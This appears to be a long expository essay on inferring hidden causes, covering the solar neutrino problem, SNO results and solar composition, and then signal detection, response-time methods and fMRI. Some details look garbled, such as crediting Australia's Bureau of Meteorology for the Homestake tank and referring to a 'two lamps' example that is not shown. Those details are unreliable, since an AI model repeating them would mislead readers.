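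This answers the worry about the Earth's core fairly well, as long as the real Earth is close enough to the standard models for the averages to be reliable. It supports realism about theories in general much less, because geophysicists can average two densities, but there is no obvious way to average two theories that disagree about what exists. Belot's argument is also incomplete. He admits that no one has precisely defined a space of all possible theories, and no general theory shows how often inverse problems have unique answers. Realists therefore have good reason not to assume that their theories have no rivals, though Belot doesn't give them enough reason to assume that such rivals exist.

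## The Sun's core from neutrinos

Light from the Sun's core never reaches us in its original form, because the gas absorbs and re-emits it countless times during the tens of thousands of years its energy takes to escape. Fusion in the core also produces neutrinos, which escape almost unhindered and reach the Earth about eight minutes later. In the 1960s the American chemist Raymond Davis set out to measure the rate of nuclear reactions in the core by counting these neutrinos. He found only about a third of the number that theory predicted. This was the solar neutrino problem, and for more than thirty years physicists did not know whether their theory of the Sun or their theory of neutrinos was wrong.

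### From argon atoms to nuclear reactions

The Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, releasing two neutrinos for each helium nucleus it makes. More than 90 percent of solar neutrinos come from the first step of the main reaction chain and have too little energy for most detectors to register. A minor branch of the chain makes boron-8, a radioactive nucleus whose decay supplies only about 0.01 percent of the total. Boron-8 neutrinos have much more energy, so the early experiments relied heavily on them.

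According to Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, Davis used a tank holding 400,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid, 1.5 kilometres down the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. The rock kept out most cosmic rays, which would have caused false counts. The fluid is rich in chlorine, and a neutrino that strikes a nucleus of chlorine-37 can turn it into radioactive argon-37. Every couple of months Davis's team flushed out the argon with helium gas and counted its decays.

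To infer conditions in the Sun's core from those decays, Davis needed to know what fraction of the argon he recovered. He checked this by adding a known amount of ordinary argon. Nuclear physics gave the chance that a chlorine nucleus captures a neutrino of a given energy. The astrophysicist John Bahcall supplied a *solar model*, which calculates how a ball of gas with the Sun's mass evolves over 4.6 billion years and is adjusted to match the Sun's present brightness, size and surface composition. The model gave the temperature and density of the core, and therefore the number of neutrinos at each energy. Davis and Bahcall also assumed that the neutrinos did not change on the way to Earth.

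Physicists state the capture rate in solar neutrino units (SNU), where one SNU is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. Bahcall's *Standard Solar Models* gives the predicted rate as 7.5 SNU in 1968 and 7.7 after three decades of refinement. The tank held roughly 2.2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so a rate of 7.7 SNU would produce about one and a half argon atoms a day, but Davis found about one every two days.

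### Was the Sun or the neutrino to blame?

The count depends on the number of neutrinos the Sun makes multiplied by the fraction that a chlorine detector can still register when they arrive. If the count is a third of what was expected, the Sun could be making a third as many neutrinos, or it could be making the full number and two thirds become undetectable. This is the same problem as with the two lamps, and counting for longer could not solve it.

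Physicists had good reason to suspect the solar model, because a small, plausible error in its central temperature would greatly change the number of neutrinos it predicted. *Solar Neutrinos* gives the flux of boron-8 neutrinos as roughly proportional to the 24th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. A core only 4.5 percent cooler than the model's would therefore produce about a third as many (0.955²⁴ ≈ 0.33).

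The other possibility was that neutrinos change type in flight. There are three types: electron, muon and tau. The Sun makes electron neutrinos, the only type Davis's chlorine could detect. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed that electron neutrinos might turn into another type. The standard theory of particles ruled this out because it treated neutrinos as massless. Astronomers had faced a similar choice over Mercury's orbit, between an unseen planet, Vulcan, and a new theory of gravity.

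The best evidence against a cooler core came from many overlapping vibrations of the Sun's surface, with periods of around five minutes. Sound waves travelling through the interior cause these vibrations, whose frequencies depend on the speed of sound at each depth. Using them to infer the interior's properties is called *helioseismology*.

The square of the sound speed is proportional to *T*/μ, where *T* is the temperature and μ is the average mass of the particles in the gas. If the core were 4.5 percent cooler and made of the same material, sound would travel about 2.3 percent more slowly there. Bahcall, Pinsonneault and colleagues found in *Are Standard Solar Models Reliable?* that the model's sound speeds matched the measured ones to within 0.2 percent over almost the whole Sun. Bahcall, Pinsonneault and Basu (2001) reported in *Solar Models* a typical difference of 0.1 percent, and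 0.06 percent in the region that produces the neutrinos.

However, sound speed depends on both temperature (T) and mean molecular weight (μ). A cooler core could have the same T/μ if fresh hydrogen mixed into it and diluted the helium, making the material lighter. *Helioseismology and solar neutrinos* (2018) describes two models that Bahcall's group tested, one with such mixing and one with the reaction that leads to boron-8 switched off. Both produced fewer neutrinos than the standard model, but their sound speeds fitted the Sun far worse.

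A comparison between detectors also counted against a cooler core. The Japanese detector Kamiokande, which responded only to boron-8 neutrinos, found about half the predicted number. Those neutrinos alone should have produced at least as much argon as Davis found, so none of the argon was left to attribute to neutrinos from beryllium-7. But the Sun makes boron-8 from beryllium-7, and a cooler core would reduce the boron-8 neutrinos more than the beryllium-7 ones.

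Bahcall wrote in *Solar Models and Solar Neutrinos* that, from the astronomical side, the need for new physics had been clear for six years. He was right that errors in the solar models had become a very hard explanation to sustain. But he was arguing by elimination, and nobody had yet detected the missing neutrinos. Sound waves also reveal the least detail about the innermost core, where the neutrinos come from.

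### Separating the types at Sudbury

In 1985 the physicist Herbert Chen proposed using heavy water, in which each hydrogen nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton, to detect solar neutrinos. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) held 1,000 tonnes of it in a transparent sphere 12 metres across, two kilometres down a nickel mine in Ontario. More than 9,000 sensors recorded the faint flashes that neutrinos caused.

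Neutrinos react with heavy water in three ways. An electron neutrino can turn a deuterium nucleus into two protons and an electron. All three types of neutrino are equally likely to split the nucleus into a proton and a neutron. Any neutrino can also knock an electron out of an atom, but muon and tau neutrinos do so about 0.154 times as often as electron neutrinos.

Let *e* be the flux of electron neutrinos and *x* the combined flux of the other two types, both in millions per square centimetre per second. The table gives the results from *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions* (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2002) and from the next phase of the experiment, published in 2003.

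| Reaction | What it measures | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus becomes two protons | e | 1.76 ± 0.11 | 1.59 ± 0.10 |
| Neutrino strikes an electron | e + 0.154x | 2.39 ± 0.26 | 2.21 ± 0.30 |
| Nucleus splits into proton and neutron | e + x | 5.09 ± 0.62 | 5.21 ± 0.47 |

The first 2002 result gives *e* = 1.76. Subtracting it from the third gives *x* = 5.09 − 1.76 = 3.33. As a test, putting both values into the second equation gives 1.76 + 0.154 × 3.33 = 2.27, which agrees with the measured 2.39. If no neutrinos had changed type, all three fluxes would have been 1.76. Ahmad and colleagues fitted all three reactions together and got 3.41 for *x*, which is 5.3 standard deviations above zero.

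The electron reaction was a weak test at Sudbury because the predictions, 2.27 with a change of type and 1.76 without, differ by only about twice the measurement's uncertainty. But Super-Kamiokande, a much larger detector in Japan, had measured the same reaction as 2.32, with an uncertainty of about 0.08. This fits 2.27 well and is about four combined uncertainties away from 1.76.

The measured total of 5.09 also agrees with the solar model's prediction of 5.05, though the closeness is partly luck, since the measurement was uncertain by about 12 percent and the prediction by up to 20 percent. Even so, the Sun was making about as many boron-8 neutrinos as Bahcall had predicted, and about two thirds of them had changed type before reaching the Earth.

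### The assumptions behind the separation

The conclusion that neutrinos change type assumes that the Sun makes practically no muon or tau neutrinos, as *Latest News from SNO* notes. This assumption is safe because making them in the usual way also requires making a muon or a tau particle, and fusion in the Sun releases far too little energy for that.

The 2002 analysis made a more questionable assumption, that boron-8 neutrinos arrive with the same energy spectrum (the same proportion at each energy) as they had when they left the core. If the chance of changing type depends on energy, as the leading theory said, the surviving electron neutrinos will have a different spectrum. The team could not tell which reaction had caused any particular flash, so they estimated how many came from each reaction using the flashes' direction, position and energy, and using the energies required this assumption.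 Of the 2,928 flashes they selected from 306 days of data, they attributed about 1,968 to the first reaction in the table, 264 to the second and 577 to the third, with the rest coming from background radiation.

Assuming an unaltered spectrum is less circular than it looks, because Ahmad and colleagues were testing the hypothesis that no neutrinos change type. If that were true, the spectrum would be unaltered. The assumption was therefore legitimate for rejecting the hypothesis, but not for measuring how many neutrinos had changed. When the team stopped using the energies, the total came out as 6.42, with an uncertainty nearly three times as large.

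For the next phase, the team dissolved two tonnes of salt in the heavy water. Chlorine in the salt captures neutrons much more readily than heavy hydrogen does, which roughly tripled the fraction of neutrons they could detect. Each capture also releases several gamma rays, so its light spreads more evenly over the sensors than light from a single electron. This let the team separate the reactions by the pattern of light instead of the energy. To avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer, they developed it on data that contained an unknown number of extra neutron events.

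Ahmed, Anthony and colleagues reported a total of 5.21 in *Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux*. Putting the old assumption back gave 4.90, only about 6 percent lower. In a third phase, the team caught the neutrons in separate counters filled with helium-3. *Independent Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* (2008) gives the result as 5.54, which agrees with the earlier totals within the uncertainties.

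These measurements could not detect a *sterile* neutrino, a hypothetical type that takes part in none of the three reactions. If the Sun had made 6 million boron-8 neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 0.9 million had become sterile, the 2002 readings would have been the same. The solar model was too uncertain to rule this out.

Physicists can study the change of type without the Sun by using reactors, because they know where a reactor is and roughly how many antineutrinos it emits. *After 60 years, here comes the Sun* (Cabrera, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes results from JUNO, a detector in China. With less than 60 days of data, JUNO measured the two main quantities that govern the change about 1.6 times as precisely as all earlier experiments combined. One of them, sin²θ, is close to the fraction of boron-8 neutrinos that should still be of the electron type when they reach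 the Earth. JUNO's value is 0.309, and the fraction measured at Sudbury in 2003 was 0.306. This agreement strongly supports the separation, provided neutrinos and antineutrinos change type in the same way.

### Did Davis observe the Sun's core?

In 1982, with the problem still unsolved, the philosopher Dudley Shapere used the solar neutrino experiment to argue that physicists can observe the Sun's core directly. Philosophers usually connected observation with perception, but his paper, *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, argues that scientists use the word differently. Nola (1986), in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge*, quotes Shapere's definition, under which an object is directly observed if a suitable receptor receives information from it and the information arrives "without interference". Light from the Sun's core fails the second condition, but neutrinos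 seemed to meet it.

In this definition, "directly" describes how the information travels. Shapere's account still relies on theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor, so physicists can observe the core directly in his sense and still have to calculate its reaction rate. Nola compares this to a driver who sees from the petrol gauge that the tank is empty. The driver doesn't need to know how the gauge works, but the claim depends on a reliable connection between the gauge and the tank, so doubts about the theory of that connection are also doubts about the observation.

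The Sudbury results showed that the theory of transmission was wrong. Most boron-8 neutrinos had changed type before they reached Homestake, so by Shapere's own definition Davis had not directly observed the rate at which the core makes them. No one in 1982 could have known this from the argon counts.

Shapere's account can be repaired, because changing a neutrino's type does not change the number of neutrinos. The reaction that splits the deuterium nucleus in heavy water is equally sensitive to all three types, so it measures their total number even if some changed type on the way. A chlorine detector registers only electron neutrinos, so its count is affected by those changes. Whether an observation is direct then depends on the property and the detector, as well as on the particle. This seems to be the best version of the view, but it gives up the simple idea that neutrinos offer a direct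 view of the core and light does not.

*Shapere on Observation* (1992) objects that Shapere's examples involve probabilities, whereas his definition of observation is absolute. It argues that the only plausible basis for the definition is how much the information changes on the way, and that even then the conditions are not enough for observation. The neutrino case supports at least the first of these claims, since a change can destroy one piece of information and leave another intact. Direct observation was also less reliable here than indirect measurement. Anyone who took Davis's count at face value would have got the core's temperature wrong, while sound waves observed at the surface pointed to the right answer.

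### What is the Sun made of?

Now that physicists understand how neutrinos change on the way to Earth, they can use them to study the Sun, as Davis intended. Cabrera and colleagues report that the boron-8 neutrino flux gives the core's temperature to about 0.7 percent. The core's composition is much less certain.

Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal. In the 1990s they estimated from sunlight that the Sun's outer layers contain between 0.0231 and 0.0274 grams of metals for every gram of hydrogen. Solar models with these values matched observations of the Sun's sound waves very well. More realistic models of the surface then lowered the estimate, and the agreement got worse. Amarsi and Grevesse (2026), in *Solar chemical composition*, recommend 0.0191 ± 0.0009, while a rival compilation from 2025 gives 0.0216 ± 0.0017. According to *The Future of Solar modelling* (2025),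 the dispute is unresolved.

If the lower values for the Sun's metal content are right, the close match that Bahcall relied on was partly a coincidence. His conclusion about neutrinos still holds, because the sound speeds in models with fewer metals are wrong by only about 1 percent at worst, and the largest error is well outside the core.

Metals affect the sound speed mainly by absorbing radiation, which changes how temperature varies with depth. The total absorption, or *opacity*, depends on how many metal atoms there are and how much each one absorbs, so a model with too few metals can have the same temperatures as one that underestimates how much each atom absorbs. In 2015 experimenters recreated conditions close to those about 70 percent of the way out from the Sun's centre and found that iron absorbs more than the amount listed in the standard tables. Amarsi and Grevesse report that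 this would remove about half of the disagreement between the solar models and the sound-wave measurements. Later experiments found only small overall discrepancies for chromium, nickel and oxygen.

Sound waves also provide an estimate of the metal content that does not use opacity, because the gas's response to compression depends slightly on its composition. The results range from 0.0175 to 0.0199, which supports the lower estimate. Since this method and the analysis of sunlight have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence for the composition of the outer layers, but it does not settle the composition of the core.

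About 1 percent of the Sun's fusion occurs through the CNO cycle, which uses carbon, nitrogen and oxygen as catalysts. *Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy* (2026) explains that, once other neutrinos have been used to determine the core's temperature, the flux of CNO neutrinos is nearly proportional to the amount of carbon and nitrogen in the core. The Borexino detector in Italy measured a flux of about 670 million CNO neutrinos per square centimetre per second. A recent model with a lower abundance of metals (elements heavier than helium) predicts 384 million.

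If the model's temperature is right, its core would need about 74 percent more carbon and nitrogen to match Borexino's CNO measurement. The model's boron-8 flux is 8 percent too low, but raising the temperature enough to correct this would increase the CNO flux by at most about 8 percent. The rival estimate of the Sun's composition has only 13 percent more metals at the surface today and 27 percent more in the cloud from which the Sun formed, which is also too little. Borexino's result is uncertain by more than 10 percent, but even the lower end of its range would require about 54 percent more carbon and nitrogen.

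Part of the difficulty comes from lithium, whose abundance in the Sun's outer layers has fallen by a factor of about 209. To explain this, modellers assume that some surface material mixes down to layers hot enough to destroy lithium. This mixing also slows the sinking of metals towards the centre, which leaves the core with fewer metals and lowers the predicted neutrino fluxes. *Solar models with protosolar accretion and turbulent mixing* (2025) considers whether the last gas to fall onto the young Sun was poor in metals, which would leave the core richer in metals than the surface. Amarsi and Grevesse say this would raise the core's metal content by only about 5 percent.

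An unknown particle that carried energy out of the core would alter the core's temperature, so one could again be proposed as the explanation. *Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy* warns that adding such a particle to a solar model also changes the initial composition the model needs to match the present Sun. Researchers who hold that composition fixed may mistake an ordinary adjustment of the model for new physics.

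Cabrera and colleagues are designing a proposed detector, SuperChooz, that could measure the CNO neutrinos more precisely. They acknowledge that estimating the core's composition from these neutrinos would still depend on a solar model. Laboratory measurements of opacity do not depend on a solar model, so they offer a better chance of separating the number of metal atoms from how much radiation each one absorbs.

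## Mental processes from response times and blood oxygen

Psychologists cannot observe mental processes directly, so they infer them from people's answers, response times and changes in the brain's blood supply. Each of these measurements combines the effects of several hidden processes, and psychologists have no theory as precise as Newton's for separating those effects.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

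In a simple hearing test, a person hears a series of short bursts of noise, half of which contain a faint tone, and says after each one whether the tone was there. The *hit rate* is the share of bursts with a tone that get a "yes", and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of bursts without a tone that get a "yes". Suppose Anna has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, while Ben has a hit rate of 98 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. Ben catches more of the tones, but perhaps only because he says yes more readily.

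*Signal detection theory* separates the two explanations. It assumes that every burst gives the listener some amount of evidence for a tone. The amount varies at random, but it is higher on average when there is a tone. The listener says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a tone and the average without one, in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, then

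d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, 84 percent of the curve lies below a point 0.994 standard deviations above the average, so z(0.84) is 0.994. Anna's sensitivity is 0.994 − (−0.994) = 1.99, and Ben's is 2.054 − 0 = 2.05. They hear the tone about equally well, but Ben's criterion is about one standard deviation lower.

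This result depends on the assumption about the noise. If a tone also increases the spread of the evidence by 25 percent, the distance between the two averages is 2.24 for Anna and 2.57 for Ben, which makes Ben the better listener. An older theory doesn't use bell curves and assumes that people either definitely detect the tone or guess. Under this theory, Anna's false alarms show that she guesses yes 16 percent of the time when she doesn't detect a tone, so she must detect 81 percent of the tones to reach 84 percent hits. By the same calculation, Ben detects 96 percent.

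All three versions fit the four percentages exactly, so the percentages cannot show which version is right. An experimenter can learn more by making the same listener more or less willing to say yes, for instance by changing the rewards, and recording the hit rate and false-alarm rate each time. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, a graph of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) will be a straight line with a slope of 1. If the listener either detects the sound or guesses, a graph of the untransformed rates will be a straight line.

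### Changing one process without the other

A formula can compute a "sensitivity" and a "criterion" from two percentages whether or not the mind contains two such processes. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, the American psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001) proposes a test based on the idea that if two processes are separate, it should be possible to change either one without changing the other. The experimenter looks for one factor that affects only the first process and another that affects only the second.

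Both factors, brightness and reward, are necessary. If brighter lights improve a person's sensitivity without changing the measured criterion, the criterion may be a separate process, or the measure may be too crude to detect any change. Showing that rewards change the measured criterion rules out the second explanation.

The difficult part is showing that something stays the same. In standard statistical tests, researchers assume that a factor has no effect and reject that assumption only if the data are clear enough, so a small, noisy experiment will appear to show that almost everything stays the same. Sternberg therefore wants researchers to report how large a change their experiment could have missed.

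His main example for signal detection is an experiment that McCarthy and Davison published in 1984. They showed six pigeons a light that was either bright or dim. The correct response was to peck the left key for bright and the right key for dim, and the birds got food for about 37 percent of their correct pecks. The experimenters used five brightness ratios, from two identical lights to one light 1.9 times as bright as the other. They also set the share of food that the birds earned on the "dim" key at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Each bird made about 1,060 choices in each of the 15 combinations.

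The birds' results fitted the straight lines with a slope of 1 expected from two equal bell curves. Changing the brightness ratio raised sensitivity from 0 to about 3.6 and hardly affected the criterion. Changing the share of the food moved the criterion but had no detectable effect on sensitivity.

Earlier experiments on people and animals had produced only half of this pattern. Changing the rewards did not affect sensitivity, but changing the stimulus also moved the criterion. Those experimenters had fixed the chance of a reward for each kind of correct answer. When two lights become harder to tell apart, a bird that prefers the left key makes a larger share of its correct pecks there, so it also earns a larger share of its food there. The experimenters were therefore unintentionally changing the incentives along with the stimulus. McCarthy and Davison avoided this by directly controlling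 the share of food earned at each key.

Even in the pigeon experiment, the separation was not perfect, because the criterion became slightly less extreme when the lights were easy to tell apart. This drift was about a seventh of what would have made the three reward conditions converge completely at the largest brightness ratio, and it could have been due to chance. But a similar study with more extreme rewards found a larger drift that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The separation also depends on how willingness is measured. Another common measure compares how probable the evidence at the criterion is with and without the signal, and in the same data it changed drastically with the brightness of the lights. The pigeon results are good evidence for two nearly separate processes, provided that the experimenter picks the right factors and the right measure.

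Sternberg also applies the test to vision, using data that Norma Graham collected for her doctoral thesis in 1970. One person looked at a strong pattern of stripes for a while and then adjusted a faint pattern until it was barely visible. The faint patterns had either broad stripes (1.3 per degree of the visual field) or fine ones (7.5 per degree). The table shows how much each kind of strong pattern raised the contrast the person needed, in logarithmic units with a standard error of 4.1.

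| Strong pattern | Rise for faint broad stripes | Rise for faint fine stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad stripes | 39.0 | 0.2 |
| Medium stripes | 28.5 | 19.1 |
| Fine stripes | 4.6 | 41.0 |

Looking at broad stripes made the person less sensitive to broad stripes, and looking at fine stripes had the same effect for fine ones, which suggests that the visual system analyses them separately. The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because it comes from one person. Seeing broad stripes and seeing fine stripes are also different tasks, so the experiment may compare two tasks instead of dividing one process into its parts, as Sternberg acknowledges.

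### Adding up response times

Often the only available measure, such as the total time a person takes to respond, combines the effects of every process involved. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to divide response time into parts by subtracting the time for a simple task from the time for a harder one. If people take 220 milliseconds to press a button when any light comes on, and 300 to press one of two buttons according to the light's colour, then by this method choosing takes 80 milliseconds. The method assumes that adding the choice leaves everything else unchanged. This may not be true, because someone who already knows which button to press can prepare the movement in advance.

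Sternberg's *additive-factor method* keeps the task the same and varies its difficulty. Suppose that recognising a digit and choosing a response happen one after the other. The response time is then the sum of two parts,

RT = u(F) + v(G),

where factor F (say, how blurred the digit is) affects only the recognition time u, and factor G (how unfamiliar the response is) affects only the choosing time v. If blurring the digit adds 50 milliseconds and an unfamiliar response adds 30, the two together should add 80. A total of 110 would mean that the factors interact.

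The prediction assumes that the processes are separate, that each factor affects only one of them, and that their times add up. If all three assumptions are true, the factors' effects must also add up, so when they do not, the experimenter knows that at least one assumption is false, but not which.

Two factors can have additive effects on a mental process without having additive effects on response time. This can happen in many models of decision-making, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a fixed amount. If that amount is 100 units and evidence arrives at 1 unit per millisecond, the decision takes 100 milliseconds. Suppose two factors each reduce the rate by 0.2 units per millisecond. Either factor alone raises the decision time to 125 milliseconds, an increase of 25. Together they reduce the rate to 0.6 and raise the decision time to about 167 milliseconds, an increase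 of 67 rather than 50.

In a later paper, *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011), Sternberg warns against the opposite mistake of treating effects that add up as proof that one process follows the other. Such effects require only that the processes' contributions combine by addition, for whatever reason.

### How parallel processing can look serial

In the 1960s Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a new digit was on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. The natural explanation is that people compare the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds for each. If they made all the comparisons at once, and extra comparisons did not slow down the others, the length of the list should hardly affect the response time.

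From 1969 onward, James Townsend showed that a *parallel* process, which makes all its comparisons at once, can produce the same response times as a *serial* process, which makes them one by one. Suppose the mind has a fixed capacity for making comparisons, which a serial process gives to one digit at a time and a parallel process divides equally among the remaining digits. With three digits, each parallel comparison starts at a third of full speed and would take 114 milliseconds on average at that rate. Because three are running, however, the first finishes after an average of 38 milliseconds. The other two then run at half speed, and the next finishes after another 38 milliseconds on average. The last gets the full capacity and takes an average of 38 more.

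Both processes take 114 milliseconds on average. If a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has been running, the two also produce exactly the same spread of times around that average. No number of trials with lists of different lengths could then distinguish them.

*Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* (Fific, 2014) describes a more demanding kind of experiment called systems factorial technology. The experimenter finds a separate factor to speed up or slow down each process and tests every combination, so two processes need four conditions and six need 64.

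The table shows why this helps. Each of two processes needs 100 milliseconds of work when fast and 150 when slow. The *contrast* in the last column is the time with both slow, minus the two times with only one slow, plus the time with both fast.

| Arrangement | Both fast | First slow | Second slow | Both slow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Parallel, waiting for both | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
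| Parallel, stopping at the first to finish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Parallel with shared capacity, waiting for both | 200 | 250 | 250 | 300 | 0 |

The contrast distinguishes a serial process from two of the parallel ones, but not from a parallel process with shared capacity, in which the total time depends only on the total amount of work. Systems factorial technology excludes this case by assuming that each factor affects only its own process. That assumption is false with shared capacity, because if the second process is slow, slowing the first one as well delays the second from 250 to 300 milliseconds. An experimenter who uses the contrast to conclude that processing is serial therefore has to justify the assumption that each factor affects only its own process in some other way.

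Averaging over people can also hide how each of them works. Fific reports that one person who repeated the same memory task four times took 455, 245, 300 and 801 milliseconds. Variation on this scale makes averaging unavoidable, and psychologists have often averaged over people as well as trials. But if all the participants work in parallel, and half wait for both processes while half stop at the first to finish, their contrasts of −50 and 50 average to 0. The group then looks serial although nobody in it is. Adding participants in the same proportions would only make the wrong answer more precise. Fific's remedy is to analyse each person separately, which requires many more trials from each.

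### What the fMRI signal measures

Brain scans seem to avoid these problems, because they measure something closer to the processes themselves. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) divides the brain into blocks a few millimetres across, called *voxels*, and records a magnetic signal from each one every second or two. The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains that haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen disturbs the magnetic field around it, which weakens the signal.

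When brain cells work harder they use more oxygen, which leaves more deoxygenated haemoglobin in the blood and should lower the fMRI signal. But blood flow usually increases by more than the cells need and washes this haemoglobin away, so the signal rises. The signal therefore combines the effects of blood flow and oxygen use, which push it in opposite directions.

The Davis model, which dates from 1998, describes how they combine. Let f be blood flow and r be oxygen use, each as a multiple of its resting value. The amount of oxygen-free haemoglobin in each millilitre of blood is proportional to r/f, since the same oxygen use has less effect on a faster stream. The volume of blood in the voxel grows with flow as f^α. The magnetic disturbance is proportional to this volume times the concentration raised to a power β, or f^α(r/f)^β. The signal therefore changes by

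signal change = M(1 − f^(α−β) r^β),

where M is the largest rise possible, which would occur if all the oxygen-free haemoglobin disappeared.

Typical values are M = 0.08, α = 0.38 and β = 1.5. If flow rises by 50 percent and oxygen use by 20 percent, the signal change is

0.08 × (1 − 1.5^(−1.12) × 1.2^1.5) = 0.08 × (1 − 0.635 × 1.315) = 0.013.

If flow rises by 10 percent and oxygen use falls by 5 percent, it is

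0.08 × (1 − 1.1^(−1.12) × 0.95^1.5) = 0.08 × (1 − 0.899 × 0.926) = 0.013.

In both cases the signal rises by about 1.3 percent, although the cells are using more oxygen in one and less in the other. A better scanner would not distinguish the two cases, for the same reason that a better meter did not help with the two lamps.

Researchers can separate the two effects by also measuring blood flow, usually by magnetically labelling the blood on its way into the brain. They also need M, which varies from place to place. One way to find it is to have the person breathe extra carbon dioxide, which increases blood flow, and assume that oxygen use stays the same. With the values above, a 1.3 percent signal rise means that oxygen use increased if flow rose by more than about 17 percent, and decreased if flow rose by less. Flow measurements in a single voxel are noisy, so researchers can easily get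 the direction of the change in oxygen use wrong.

### Does the signal follow oxygen use?

In December 2025, Samira Epp and colleagues published *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* in Nature Neuroscience. BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) is the technical name for the fMRI signal. The researchers scanned 40 people during several tasks. In the main task, people saw three numbers and chose the number that came next. In the comparison task, they judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel.

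The researchers estimated oxygen use from blood flow and the fraction of oxygen the tissue removed from the blood. They estimated this fraction from other magnetic measurements and the volume of blood in each voxel, which they measured with an injected contrast agent. In about 40 percent of the voxels where the fMRI signal clearly changed, they found that oxygen use had changed in the opposite direction. TUM (2025), the Munich university that announced the result, suggests that future brain maps could show oxygen consumption itself, without relying on assumptions about blood flow.

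The finding attracted wide attention, and some took it to mean that fMRI could not be trusted. Huth, a critic of the finding, replied with a simulation in which the signal and oxygen use always moved together. When he added moderate measurement noise, they appeared to disagree in about 40 percent of cases.

Researchers in Hamburg, Leipzig and Berkeley then reanalysed the data that Epp and colleagues had made public. Their paper, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, uses complete data from 38 of the participants. They repeated the original comparison and found that the BOLD signal and oxygen use changed in opposite directions in about 35 percent of the 19,190 responding voxels. But this comparison used only the average change in oxygen use across participants and ignored how much the change varied between them.

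The change in oxygen use varied widely across participants. In a typical responding voxel, its standard deviation was 3.72 times its average. With 38 participants, the average was therefore about 1.7 standard errors from zero, while researchers usually require about 2 before they trust the direction of a change. The average change in the fMRI signal was 3.8 standard errors from zero.

The table gives the result when the reanalysis counted only voxels with a statistically significant change in oxygen use.

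| Voxels | Same direction | Opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responding | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Signal rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Signal fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

A stricter test asked whether participants consistently agreed on the direction. It classified only 65 voxels as moving together and 10 as moving apart.

The journal eLife published the reanalysis with two referees' reports, and one referee objected that it treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Sternberg warned about this mistake, and the objection is a good one. If a voxel shows no significant change in oxygen use, the measurement may have been too noisy, or oxygen use may really have stayed the same while the signal rose. The second possibility would not support the usual interpretation of fMRI. The reanalysis shows that the data do not support the figure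 of 40 percent, but it does not show that the signal follows oxygen use in the other three quarters of the brain regions that responded.

The second referee asked whether the reanalysis found fewer opposing voxels partly because it selected the responding voxels differently. The referee also suggested that the original measurements might contain systematic errors. The contrast agent measures all the blood in a voxel, whereas the fMRI signal comes mainly from the veins and capillaries. In a voxel with a large artery, the method could overestimate the relevant volume and get oxygen use wrong in every participant.

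The oxygen estimates also depended partly on the fMRI signal they were meant to test. According to the reanalysis, Epp and colleagues did not measure every magnetic property again during the tasks. To limit noise, they calculated one of them from its resting value and the change in the fMRI signal.

In voxels where the direction of the change in oxygen use was clear, oxygen use almost always rose when the fMRI signal rose. But when the signal fell, oxygen use still rose in about nine out of ten of these voxels. This fits earlier studies that measured metabolism by positron emission tomography, which uses radioactive tracers. A researcher who interprets a drop in the fMRI signal as a drop in the brain's energy use therefore runs a considerable risk of being wrong.

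### From an active region to a mental process

Most people who use fMRI measure blood oxygen to learn about thoughts and feelings. Suppose that volunteers look at photographs of a product, and a brain region that often responds during fear becomes active. A researcher might conclude that the product frightens them. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack drew attention to the weakness of this step, called *reverse inference*. Experiments usually show that a mental process activates a region. Reverse inference means concluding from the region's activity that the process is occurring, which is safe only if few other processes activate the same region.

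Bayes's rule shows how much the activity should change the researcher's mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(active if process occurs) / P(active if it does not).

If a brain region is active in 80 percent of tasks that involve fear and 40 percent of tasks that do not, seeing it active doubles the odds that a task involves fear. A researcher who put the chance of fear at 20 percent before seeing the activity should raise it to 33 percent. If the region were active in only 5 percent of the other tasks, the odds would rise sixteenfold and the chance would be 80 percent. The strength of the inference depends mostly on how often the region is active without fear, which researchers cannot learn from experiments on fear alone.

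Estimating that frequency requires a large collection of experiments on other tasks, and researchers must decide which of them involved fear. A task that its designers labelled "attention" may also have frightened people. The calculation also assumes that the region was active, although the fMRI signal shows only that the balance between blood flow and oxygen use changed. Either step can fail without the other. The signal might accurately reflect nerve cell activity in a region that serves a dozen purposes, or misrepresent it in a region that serves only one.

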